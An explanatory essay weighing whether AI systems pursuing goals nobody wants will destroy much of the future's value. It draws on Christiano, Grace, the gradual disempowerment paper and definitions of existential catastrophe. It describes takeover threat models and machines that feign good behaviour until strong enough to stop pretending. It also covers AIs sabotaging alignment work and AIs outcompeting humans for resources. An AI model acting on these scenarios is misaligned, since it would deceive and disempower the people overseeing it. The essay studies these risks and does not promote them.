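# Whether AI systems pursuing goals nobody wants will destroy most of the future's value

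## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The claim is that over the next century AI systems will come to steer events toward goals that no person, company or government wants, and that this will destroy a large share of the value the long-run future could have had. The long-run future includes everything that people, their descendants and whatever comes after them might make of the world. The loss could happen without anyone dying, though people might die, and without the AI systems hating anyone. A world could be busy, rich and peaceful and still be directed toward goals that people would find pointless if they looked at them closely.

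### Christiano's third impact

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave a short and unusually calm version of the idea in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (Christiano, 2014). He credited many of his points to the researcher Carl Shulman and thought most of them were much older. Christiano posted the essay on his blog, Rational Altruist, on 23 August 2014. A later copy is dated 23 August 2013, but that must be a mistake, because the essay mentions *Humans Need Not Apply*, a video about automation and jobs. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*, reported on 17 August 2014 that the video had appeared only that Thursday.

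Christiano gave human-level AI a better than one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime, and he named three effects he thought would matter most. Economic growth would speed up by a factor of ten or more. Human wages would fall, probably very far, as machines learned to do everything people can do. Human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future. He thought the first two were likely and, on balance, good for people. He called the third more speculative and probably bad, but also easier to prevent and more important in the long run.

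Christiano's reasoning starts with the processes that decide how the world will look in fifty years. Most of them have no aim and push the world in more or less random directions. An asteroid may hit, the continents shift, and bottles pile up in landfills because people keep throwing them away. People are the exception, because they want things and act to get them. Someone who wants a building to stay up does whatever seems likely to keep it up, and tries something else if that fails. As human abilities grow, these deliberate efforts shape the world more, relative to the aimless processes. Christiano drew the hopeful conclusion that if humans last, the far future should look roughly the way humans want it to look. He meant "want" broadly, to include the wish for a rich and varied world and concern for other creatures.

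This is already debatable. Nobody decided that farming should displace hunting and gathering; it happened as millions of people pursued their own ends. So people can each pursue goals without anyone steering the overall course. This objection weakens the hopeful conclusion more than the worry, though, because a second set of goals competing with human ones would be new whether or not anyone has steered that course.

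Organisations are the nearest thing so far to a rival force. A company can have a mission that no living person cares about for its own sake, and it could in principle lobby, invent and hire to bring about a world that suits the mission. Christiano wrote that it would be surprising, though not unthinkable, to find PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources and spending them on a corporate purpose of no interest to any human. This doesn't happen because PepsiCo consists of people, and the law requires them to act in the interest of other people.

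Automation could remove that check if machines manage the company and pursue profit. Profit is useful to society as a means, since a firm can create value for others while earning it, but it is worth nothing as a final end. Society might insist that the firm seek profit only so far as profit serves human interests. Christiano thought that sounded complicated and declined to predict whether it would happen. Supervision also gets harder with scale. He imagined some fraction of 7 billion people managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. Each overseer would have at least a thousand workers, then at least ten thousand, and the workers would be increasingly better at planning than the overseer. The systems that people left alone would outnumber and outperform the ones they watched closely.

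He also doubted that people would resist much. He thought most people don't much care whether the beings who control resources share their long-term values. Machines might argue persuasively for equal moral standing, and a tolerant society would hesitate to take their property or forbid their goals. He was saddened by the prospect of descendants devoted to uninteresting values that people had given them "because they were easily specified and instrumentally useful at the time".

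This is much weaker than the full claim. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* contains no estimate of how much value the future would lose, and Christiano left open that machines might serve human interests, share human values, or have other worthwhile values. He thought coordination by governments or among researchers was more likely to prevent a future shaped by goals nobody wants than to hold back growth or keep wages up.

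Three months earlier, Christiano (2014) considered why such a shift might be permanent in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*. He began with a deliberately crude model in which whoever controls a share of the world's resources today uses them to produce tomorrow's resources, and controls those too. A patient owner of 1% who reinvests everything keeps at least 1% for a very long time. History has not worked like this, mainly because the most important resource is people, and nobody controls the next generation. Children form their own values. Most income goes to wages, so 1% of the world's capital earns only about 0.3% of world output. Owners die and leave their affairs to managers whose goals differ slightly from theirs.

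The crude model starts to look realistic when machines are the workforce, because whoever makes or owns a machine can "probably, eventually" set its values directly, the owner of capital also owns the labour, and software managers never have to retire. Christiano argued that the distribution of influence could then become fixed at the very time when much of it was passing to machines with alien values. He considered this plausible but far from certain, and borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase about the world ending in a whimper rather than a bang to describe an end without any single identifiable disaster.

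The argument has a tension. If owners can choose a machine's values exactly, it is not obvious why those values would turn out alien. The worry seems to depend on people giving machines influence before they know how to choose the machines' values.

### Misaligned AI

Misaligned AI is the usual name for a machine with the wrong goals. In an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Christiano defined an AI system as aligned if it is trying to do what the people it works for want, and misaligned if it is not.

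Under this definition, whether a system is aligned depends on what it is trying to do. A diagnostic program that aims at the patient's recovery and misreads a scan is aligned but incompetent. A surveillance system that faithfully tracks down a dictator's critics is aligned with the dictator. A trading system is misaligned if its owners want honest profits and it has learned to pursue profit by any means the auditors miss, even in a year when it makes everybody richer.

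The standard example is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible while humanity wants to flourish. The future becomes some compromise between paperclips and flourishing, as Filan's guest put it, and if the machines are far more competent than people, the compromise may be nearly all paperclips. Christiano thought it fair to compare misaligned AI to a bad employee, as long as one imagines ten bad employees for every living person. Scale matters because misalignment alone is a modest defect, and civilisation already functions with many people whose goals conflict with their employers'.

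### Expected value and the far future

Nobody knows how the future will go, so any claim about how much of its value will be lost has to average over possibilities. Rational choice theory does this by calculating expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where an outcome's utility is how preferable it is to the alternatives and its weight is the probability that the act will lead to it. For example, a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of paying £300 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of £3.

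The expected value of the future works the same way. If the long-run future could go in ways 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and values v₁, v₂, v₃, then

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Some invented numbers show how a loss appears in this sum. Suppose a splendid future is worth 100, a mediocre one 50 and a ruined one nothing, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The expected value is 60 + 15 + 0 = 75. Now suppose misaligned AI moves 20 percentage points of probability from splendid to ruined. The expected value falls to 40 + 15 + 0 = 55, a loss of a little over a quarter. But no one in any of the three futures lives in a world that is a quarter worse, because only the probabilities have changed, and there is still a 70% chance that AI does not ruin the future. This is why claims such as "AI makes the future 20% worse in expectation" are easy to misread.

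The far future gets so much weight in this sum mostly because so many people could live in it. The standard argument comes from *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper sets out the arithmetic. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, or ten million centuries. With ten billion lives in each century, surviving to the end would mean 10¹⁷ lives. If humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, the expected number is still 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, which is more than ten thousand future lives for each person now alive. Any real chance of settling space, or of creating digital minds that can feel, raises the figure further.

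People build on this to argue for strong longtermism, which is roughly the view that the most important feature of what anyone does today is its effect on the far future. This view is contested. Greaves and Tarsney note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of it, and leave open whether there are many ways to improve the far future or just a few. People also disagree about whether adding happy people to the world is good in itself. Greaves and MacAskill think the case for strong longtermism doesn't need that assumption, because one can instead try to improve the lives of a large future population, given that it exists (Southan 2022, *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*). Someone who sees no loss in lives that never begin may care less about a future that AI with unwanted goals leaves empty, but still care a great deal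 about one in which a vast population lives badly.

A person can accept the claim about AI without accepting strong longtermism, which is a thesis about what matters most in present choices. But the size of the loss depends on how much weight a person gives to later centuries. If value a thousand years from now counts for almost nothing, nearly all the future's value lies in the next few generations, and a change that spoils only what comes afterwards barely reduces the total.

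### Five parts and two readings

The claim packs several predictions into one sentence, and people who reject it often reject different ones. It has five parts:

1. Such goals will arise. Some powerful AI systems will pursue ends that no person or institution wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the paraphrase of their critic Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing that training on data produced a mind tells one little about what it will want outside training.
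2. They will gain control. An unwanted goal can exist harmlessly for as long as people can overrule it, as they can overrule PepsiCo. It has to outweigh human wishes in deciding what happens.
3. The result will be worth little. This does not follow from the goals being unwanted, since machines might value things that turn out to be good.
4. The loss will last. A lost century is one ten-millionth of a billion years, so a bad period that ends in recovery costs almost nothing on that scale.
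5. The loss will exceed the losses from all other causes together. Those causes include war, tyranny, plain waste, and value drift, the change in what people themselves care about over generations.

The first four predictions must all be true for unwanted machine goals to destroy much of the long-run future's value. The comparison with other causes is a separate question. A person could accept all four predictions and expect an enormous loss, but still believe that humans left to themselves would waste even more.

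The claim can mean that AI with unwanted goals will destroy more than half of the future's expected value (the strong reading) or a smaller but still large fraction, say a tenth or a fifth (the weak reading). In the simplest case, the expected loss is the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by its severity, meaning the fraction of value lost if it happens. Neither number can be larger than one, so their product can exceed one half only if each of them does. The strong reading therefore requires that the bad outcome is more likely than not and that it destroys most of the value at stake. The weak reading requires much less. A one-in-four chance of losing 80% of the value is enough, because the expected loss is 20%.

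People often believe that a takeover by misaligned AI would ruin nearly everything but probably won't happen. They hold the weak reading or neither, depending on how small they think the chance is. In conversation, their belief can easily be mistaken for the strong reading.

The choice of reading also determines whether the comparison with other causes, the fifth part of the claim, needs its own evidence. If AI destroys more than half of the future's value, the other causes together can only destroy less, so the fifth part follows automatically. If AI destroys 20%, other causes might destroy another 20% or most of what remains, and the comparison has to be investigated separately. Christiano's own later remarks fit the weak reading. Talking to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message for future civilisations*, he called AI that does not do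 what people want one of the main ways to spoil the long-term future, though a somewhat smaller part of the whole problem than he had once thought. In 2021 he told Filan his guess was that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which he described as a minority of humanity's total shortfall.

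## What counts as an outcome no human or institution wants

Christiano's guess of 10% or 20% was about the loss from failing to align AI, whereas the claim here is about a future that nobody wants. The two overlap a good deal, but a misaligned machine can leave the future more or less intact, and the future could also become something nobody wants even if every machine does what its owner asked. How much of the loss to blame on misaligned AI depends on how one counts these two kinds of cases.

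### The definition

An outcome is unwanted if no human or human-run institution aims at it or would endorse it. Aiming at an outcome means acting to bring it about. Endorsing it means accepting it while clearly understanding what it contains and what the alternatives were.

Both tests are necessary. Nobody aimed at the English language or the spread of farming, so the first test alone would make much of the modern world unwanted. But plenty of people would endorse English and farming if asked. Endorsement also has to cover compromises, because a fair division of the future among people who disagree would probably be nobody's first choice. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about people slowly losing influence. In a discussion of it on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, one doubtful commenter asked for a believable story that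 ends with AI systems colonising the stars to serve values that no single human endorses and that aren't a reasonable compromise between human values.

"No human" can't be taken quite literally. Among eight billion people, somebody will welcome almost anything, even a galaxy turned into paperclips, so if one person's approval were enough, almost no outcome would count as unwanted. One person's aim should count if it played a substantial part in producing the outcome, as a dictator's would. Approval after the fact should count only if it comes from more than a few people. This standard is vague, but few of the futures people worry about seem to be borderline cases.

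### Whose wants count

Suppose a company trains a model that an insurer uses to settle claims, and a claimant argues with it about a flooded kitchen. The insurer wants low payouts, the claimant wants her money, the developer wants to avoid a scandal, and voters may favour a rule that both firms dislike, so no system can satisfy all of them.

Alignment is therefore always alignment with someone, whom Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls the operator, or H. The claims system may be perfectly aligned if H is the insurer, but it is misaligned if H is the claimant. Anyone who blames a loss on misaligned AI has to say who H is first. In a survey question about AI not doing what its deployers wanted, H is the deployer.

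An outcome can count as wanted if even one person or institution aimed for it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers whether the people who set an AI system's norms coerce users who don't endorse those norms. If there is coercion, the paper attributes it primarily to the person or organisation that chose the norms, with the AI as the means. The claimant has the same kind of complaint. She lost to another party who wanted her to lose, which may be unjust, but the outcome was still wanted. An unwanted outcome would dismay the developer, the insurer, the claimant and the voters alike.

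### Wants now or wants after reflection

People's present wants are a poor guide to a future thousands of years long, and they conflict with each other. A person may want both to keep a cherished belief and to avoid a disaster that the belief makes more likely. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that when a choice has both good and bad consequences, an AI adviser can get a different "preference" from someone depending on which consequence it draws attention to. The person could end up miserable or dead even if the adviser followed their preferences as faithfully as possible.

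The usual remedy is to count what people would want if they had better information and time to reflect. But reflection needs a starting point and a procedure. A co-author of the paper worried in the same discussion that letting machines extrapolate from conflicting values could lead to arbitrary outcomes, including very bad ones. Another participant thought this was manageable, since people could order their machines not to extrapolate toward anything that involves killing or torturing them. That would rule out the worst outcomes, but it wouldn't settle which of the others people "really" want.

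David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and another co-author, tried to avoid the problem in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He said that if roughly the people who exist now stay in charge and flourish, they can work out what they want, and if they decide the universe should belong to some magnificent new kind of being, they can create it. Wiblin objected that some things might be valuable whether or not anyone believes it, so machines could bring about a good future that no human had endorsed. Duvenaud called that a weird corner case. Even if it is rare, it shows that calling a future "unwanted" describes people's attitudes to it and leaves open how valuable it is.

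Under this definition, an outcome counts as unwanted only if people don't aim at it now and wouldn't endorse it if they saw clearly. This keeps the category small and excludes a strange future that people today would dislike but would come to approve of after careful thought.

### Four cases with one machine or one firm

The easy case is an AI system that pursues a goal of its own, such as filling the world with paperclips, when its operators asked for something else. Nobody wants that outcome, and misaligned AI would have caused it.

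An AI system that obeys a dictator may do terrible and permanent damage, but the dictator wants the result, so the loss belongs under human seizures of power. If only wants after reflection counted, somebody could argue that the dictator would be ashamed of his empire if he were properly informed and had a thousand years to think. The empire would then be an outcome that nobody would endorse, in the same category as the paperclips. The first test prevents this because the dictator did aim at the empire.

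Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* gives an example of a harmless honest mistake. An assistant goes to buy apples because it believes that H, the person it works for, likes them, but H prefers oranges. Like the program that misread a scan, the assistant is aligned, but it is wrong about what H prefers.

Most mistakes of this kind do no lasting harm, since an aligned assistant that learns about the oranges goes back to the shop. A mistake can matter on the scale of the whole future only if nobody can undo it. Christiano mentions in passing a mistake that might qualify, in which an aligned AI builds an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. If the second AI took over, the outcome would be unwanted and a misaligned system would have done the damage, but the cause would be an aligned system's error. It seems reasonable to count this as misalignment, because the second AI's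 goals make the loss last, though someone who wanted to know what to fix might still call it an accident.

PepsiCo is a harder case, because three different histories could put 30% of the world's resources in the company's hands, as Christiano imagined. In the first, shareholders tell automated managers to maximise profit and pay it out, and people spend the money on things they like. Some may object to the inequality, but the outcome isn't unwanted. In the second, the founders order the managers to reinvest all profits forever, and the managers carry on after the founders die. Nobody benefits. The managers are obeying their last instruction, but with the founders dead, it is hard to say whether they are trying to do what the people they work for want. In the third, the managers have learned to pursue growth for its own sake and the board can no longer stop them, which is clearly misalignment.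 The company's accounts might look much the same in all three cases, apart from where the profits went.

Under the definition's "human-run" condition, a firm's aims count as human aims while people run it, even if those aims are silly. When the directors only sign what the software drafts, the firm's purpose is no longer evidence of what anyone wants, though there is no sharp line between the two situations.

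Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) gives an example that is even harder to sort. It starts from three common labels for AI disasters. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it but its creators didn't. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. Grace then imagines Bob, who can buy an AI system that plans business strategy. The system will make his business thrive and change his life, and he will struggle if he doesn't buy it. The only real goal of these systems is for certain businesses to succeed on paper. Bob suspects that they will control everything within several hundred years if people keep buying them. He buys one anyway, much as a firm today buys petrol vans while sincerely expecting a climate catastrophe in the distant future. Eventually the systems put all the resources in the universe into many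 thriving 21st-century businesses.

The systems' values won, so this looks like misalignment. It also looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly preferred this outcome to a long and glorious human future in which he had a worse business. And the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob may have blundered, which would make it an accident. Grace concludes that the outcome required both Bob's choice and the machine's values, and that it may make no sense to attribute it to only one of them. She thinks this could be a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

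The far future in Bob's story counts as unwanted under the definition, though the definition doesn't settle who is to blame. Bob wanted a good business during his own lifetime and accepted that other people would bear the later consequences. Nobody, including Bob, wants a universe full of nominal businesses, just as people who drive don't want climate change.

### Many obedient machines

In the last case, every AI system is aligned and does what its owner asks, but nobody wants the combined result. The main argument that this could happen comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who also presented it at the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

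The argument begins with the claim that large social systems serve people as well as they do partly because they need them. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs living people to pass it on. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his view, democracy spread because countries that educated their people and gave them a say built richer economies and better armies. Cultures were similarly constrained, because customs that left people unable to feed themselves tended to disappear along with those people.

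If AI does nearly all the work and thinking more cheaply than people, institutions no longer need them. Firms replace people because their rivals are doing so, and they need no motive beyond staying in business. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to represent its citizens. Politicians rely on AI advisers, at first with good results. Media and companionship come increasingly from machines, and ideas can spread even if they do nothing to keep humans alive.

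Today people use one system to correct another. Voters regulate companies, workers strike to put pressure on governments, and newspapers embarrass both. The argument is that these checks would weaken together. People without earnings have less political influence, a government that needs them less has less reason to protect their property, and a state with powerful AI can shape culture in ways that make organised resistance harder. Duvenaud adds that many unemployed citizens would have time to protest, and that governments might restrict their freedom because the protests would otherwise be so effective.

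The final step is competition for resources. Duvenaud first expects a long, pleasant period when services are nearly free and people live in luxury while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually, he thinks, land or energy will become scarce. An acre that keeps a few families comfortable could support millions of virtual beings, and the rest of society will come to regard the families as "criminally decadent". Kulveit and colleagues conclude that disempowerment could be permanent and could end in extinction or something similar. They think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

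People could lose control to AI systems and still get an outcome they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity can keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. It also describes the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between AI that exercises power over people, AI that undermines their ability to get what they want, and AI that plays the key part in deciding humanity's future. People could still be delighted with their future in the third case. The argument for gradual disempowerment has to show both that AI systems would make the decisions and that those decisions would be bad by human standards.

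### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is about ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, grants that human wages will disappear but points out that people own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from newly built machines may push those wages down to subsistence. If AI wages stay higher, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper defending AI-run corporations, gives a similar answer to the worry about disempowerment. Taxes might discourage AI systems less than they discourage people, since a machine may have no clear sense of leisure, and humans would still elect representatives and regulate.

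Duvenaud replies that formal ownership has failed to protect owners before. English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see industry growing around them, yet most of the new wealth went elsewhere. Kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. He admits that he has no decisive account of how people would lose even a small permanent income. His examples are also weaker than they first appear, because the aristocrats lost out to other people. Their decline shows that owners can lose their position, but not that humanity can.

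*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes the worry more precise by considering an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them. It uses δ for what people lose, compared with their position before AI, if bargaining with the AI fails. δ would be zero if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching human resources. It becomes positive once the AI wants people's land, energy or materials and can outbid them. Growth doesn't remove the danger, because even in a huge economy an indifferent AI has no reason to set aside the small fraction that people need. People's leverage lasts only while the AI's dependence on them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, is greater than the share they need. This is a good answer to the view that trade will protect humanity from AIs with their own goals. It applies much less to obedient AIs, because an AI that does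 what its owner wants is not indifferent to its owner.

The critics' other main objection is that somebody would notice. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them can have a truthful, superhuman AI adviser to explain that the present course ends in ruin. They have strong reasons to avoid that, and dealing with each other repeatedly makes cooperation easier. A critic in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion went further, saying they might not need to cooperate, because shareholders and board members want to keep their own power and would vote against arrangements that take it away.

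The best of several replies from the paper's defenders is that a company that waits days for its human directors to make a thoughtful decision won't last long against a rival whose machines can simulate a meeting in seconds. The critic answered that the directors needn't make every decision. They could ask for advice occasionally, or let a loyal AI decide everything for them, since what matters is who gets to spend the profits. That seems right as long as the AI really is loyal and the directors have told it to protect their position as well as to win.

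Another participant doubted that people would ask or listen, and proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies foolish preferences doesn't create wisdom out of nothing. If half of the relevant officials let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race and the other half refused, the race would continue. If half the officials in an epidemic asked how to make testing legal and the others asked how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment, testing could stay illegal. One response was that people who listen to good advice will keep their own share of influence. If they were 1% of humanity, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but it would fall only once. Whether that is reassuring depends on how value grows with resources. Someone who thinks a future with a hundredth of the resources is worth about a hundredth as much would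 call that loss a catastrophe.

A co-author accepted that the objection from aligned advisers was good and said the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. If coordination is easy, people may be fine, but if it is hard, they may foresee a bad outcome and still bring it about. In his example, a government installs a slightly superhuman AI, and factions fight over whether its instructions should favour world peace or the national interest. The AI gets a muddle of directives that the factions keep editing, and it ends up pursuing the growth of some power structure and permanently marginalising everyone else. The critic agreed that aligning an AI to a target so far from humanity's interests could be disastrous. But the AI in this example follows the muddled directives rather than any person, so the example no longer describes a world in which every AI obeys a person.

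The pure case, in which all machines are loyal and all humans lose, is the least convincing of the five. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such futures are possible but ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also describes a more plausible version that needs fewer unlikely assumptions, in which the machines are slightly misaligned but don't seek power, and people grow used to letting them pursue their own interests some of the time. "If an AI wants to make paperclips, maybe that's a good use of resources," someone says, while privately seeing no value in it. People who refuse to think this way use AI less and lose ground. Even this situation may not be stable, since millions of AI systems working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed would probably either fix the remaining defects or turn out to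 be sabotaging the work.

### How the lines change the share

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the sorting. Suppose that AI, in all its forms, will cost 25% of the future's expected value, divided like this:

| Case | Is the AI trying to do what its operators want? | Does anyone want the outcome? | Usual label | Invented loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a goal of its own | No | No | Misalignment | 8% |
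| AI that obeys a dictator | Yes | Yes | Misuse | 6% |
| Honest mistake that nobody can undo | Yes | No | Accident | 2% |
| Firm that profits for no one's benefit | Depends on its orders | No | Disputed | 4% |
| Many obedient AIs | Yes | No | Collective failure | 5% |

If misaligned AI is blamed only for the first row, it accounts for 8 of the 25 percentage points lost, or about a third. Adding the automated firms gives 12, or nearly half. Counting every outcome nobody wants leaves out only the dictator and gives 19, or about three quarters. If only wants that survive reflection count, and the dictator would reject the outcome on reflection, the total is all 25. People who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree about the claim. Someone who counts only the first row would deny even the weak reading, because 8% is less than a tenth, while someone who counts everything except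 the dictator would think 19% was close to the stronger end of that reading.

Real histories will also combine causes that a table puts in separate rows. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the future he considers most likely goes some way toward gradual disempowerment and then ends with a failure of alignment or a faster takeover. To put numbers on Grace's point about Bob, suppose such a history loses 10% of the future's value and would not happen without both weakened institutions and misaligned machines. Either better alignment or better institutions would prevent the loss, so the full 10% can be attributed to each cause, and the two attributions add up to 20%.

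Published guesses also often combine outcomes somebody wants with outcomes nobody wants. One participant in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion put about 40% on something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, and perhaps 10% on a direct takeover by scheming AI. A small group that concentrates power generally wants that power, so the 40% covers both kinds of outcome and is little help in estimating the probability of either.

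What a person values can change the estimates even more. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70% to 80%. When Wiblin asked what the number would be if Duvenaud valued a lively future full of intelligent beings doing things he doesn't now find beautiful, Duvenaud said only 5% or 10%, to account for the chance that some stable ruler locks in the wrong values.

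## How a loss of future value is measured

Duvenaud's figures are probabilities of doom. Christiano's 10% or 20% is the fraction of the future's value lost, averaged over good and bad outcomes. People quote both as estimates of "AI risk", and because both are percentages, they are easy to confuse. Someone who expects a 20% chance of a disaster that would destroy half of the future's value would give 20% as the probability of disaster and 10% as the expected loss.

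Estimating the probability of a disaster requires a rule for which events are bad enough to count. Estimating the expected fraction of the future's value that will be lost doesn't require that rule, but it does require a scale for valuing whole futures. Much of the disagreement about the expected fraction is about this scale.

### Which events count as existential catastrophes

The best-known rule comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe happens when such a risk comes true. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists cases where a civilisation stagnates forever, reaches the limits of technology in a dismally flawed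 way, or reaches them in good shape and then ruins itself.

An AI civilisation that outlived humanity might well count as intelligent life from Earth. If so, a universe of paperclip factories wouldn't be an extinction under Bostrom's definition. It would be a flawed future, and it would count as a catastrophe because the definition also covers destroying the potential for "desirable" development.

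The words "permanent" and "drastic" cause more trouble. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagined a totalitarian regime taking over the Earth and leaving humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape and recover, the loss wasn't permanent. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. By this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe when it happens, even if people later escape. Losing the last chance of escape would be another catastrophe, because it would remove most of the remaining expected value.

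Measuring loss as a drop in expected value suits AI well, since people might lose control in stages. The expected value of the future would fall somewhat if people handed the economy and the army to machines they could still switch off, and it would fall further if they lost the ability to switch them off.

It is still unclear how large a "large fraction" is. The philosopher Hilary Greaves wrote the condition out as a formula. In a slightly simplified notation, Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats an event C as an existential catastrophe if

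V − V_C > α × (V − V_X)

where V is the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C is its expected value if C happens, V_X is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly, and α is the threshold. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The choice of threshold can matter a lot. Suppose the future is worth 41 in expectation, extinction would make it worth 0, and a takeover by misaligned AI would make it worth 5. The takeover would destroy 36 of the 41, or 88%, so it would count as an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. If two people agreed on every detail of the takeover, including a 20% chance that it happens, the one using the 50% threshold would put the probability of this kind of existential catastrophe at 20%, and the one using the 90% threshold would put it at zero.

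Greaves also distinguishes events that destroy value from events that reveal it has been destroyed. In one of the paper's examples, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, although the discovery has destroyed nothing. Similarly, if researchers find that a model has been deceiving them, they should probably expect a worse future than before, but the finding may well make the future better.

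Christiano told Filan that he has no sharp cutoff between giant drops in the future's value and moderate ones, and that he often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. By this measure, a 50% chance that slightly misaligned machines reduce the future's value by 30% is an expected loss of 15%. Someone who counts only existential catastrophes would probably record no loss in this case.

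The gap between the two measures can lead to bad decisions, according to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Its main example is a choice about whether to form a strong world government. Without one, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. With one, that chance falls to zero, but the government is more authoritarian and less diverse, which makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the value of the future given that people avoid it, the change in expected value is

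(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

Setting K_old at 1, this comes to 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04, so the government does more harm than good. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Because it considers only that probability, it wrongly recommends the government here.

The measures would rarely conflict if nearly all likely futures were either very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that this is true. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that it probably isn't, partly because groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, and the future could then have almost any fraction of the best possible value.

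### Christiano's estimate

Christiano guesses that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He told Filan that this figure is unconditional, so it already allows for the chance that people succeed. If he learned that people would fail at alignment as badly as possible, he would expect a loss close to 100%, but not total, because the result is probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth.

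Those two answers imply a rough probability of total failure. If total failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value and partial failure would destroy none, an expected loss of 10% to 20% means about a 10% to 20% chance of total failure. Partial failure would presumably destroy some value too, so the chance of total failure should be lower, or the chance of at least some failure higher. Christiano didn't break the number down further.

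Christiano had given a similar figure in an earlier conversation with the research group AI Impacts, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by people concerned with the long term could cut this to 5%. He started from the fact that people will obviously try to build AI that does what they want, then considered two arguments for doom. The first is that a machine with bad intentions may behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. The second is that nobody has a crisp enough concept of "doing the right thing" to select machines for it. But he thought these arguments could fail because the problem might not exist, moderate effort might solve it, or people might coordinate to avoid building the dangerous systems. He gave each of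 these possibilities a decent probability, and any one of them would be enough to avoid doom.

Christiano's figure is a considered judgement rather than a calculation. It is easy to confuse with the estimates of 10% to 20% that Bostrom described in 2013 as fairly typical for total existential risk this century. Those estimates are for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, while Christiano was giving the expected loss from one cause.

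### Probability, severity and baseline

For a single bad outcome, the expected loss is

loss = probability × severity × baseline

The baseline is the expected value of the same world with AI that does what people want. In the formula, severity is the fraction of this baseline that a takeover would destroy, whereas Bostrom graded severity in words, from imperceptible to crushing.

Let the best feasible future be worth 1 and extinction 0. Suppose that people with obedient machines would on average achieve half of what they could, so the baseline is 0.5. Suppose also that the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI is 0.2 and its severity is 0.9, because the machines might still do a few things of value. All of these numbers are invented. The loss is

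0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09

This is 18% of the baseline, which falls within Christiano's range. The expected value of the future drops from 0.5 to 0.41.

Compared with the best feasible future, though, 0.41 is a shortfall of 0.59, and 0.5 of that would exist even if AI worked perfectly. The takeover accounts for the other 0.09, or about 15% of the shortfall, which is a minority, as in Christiano's estimate.

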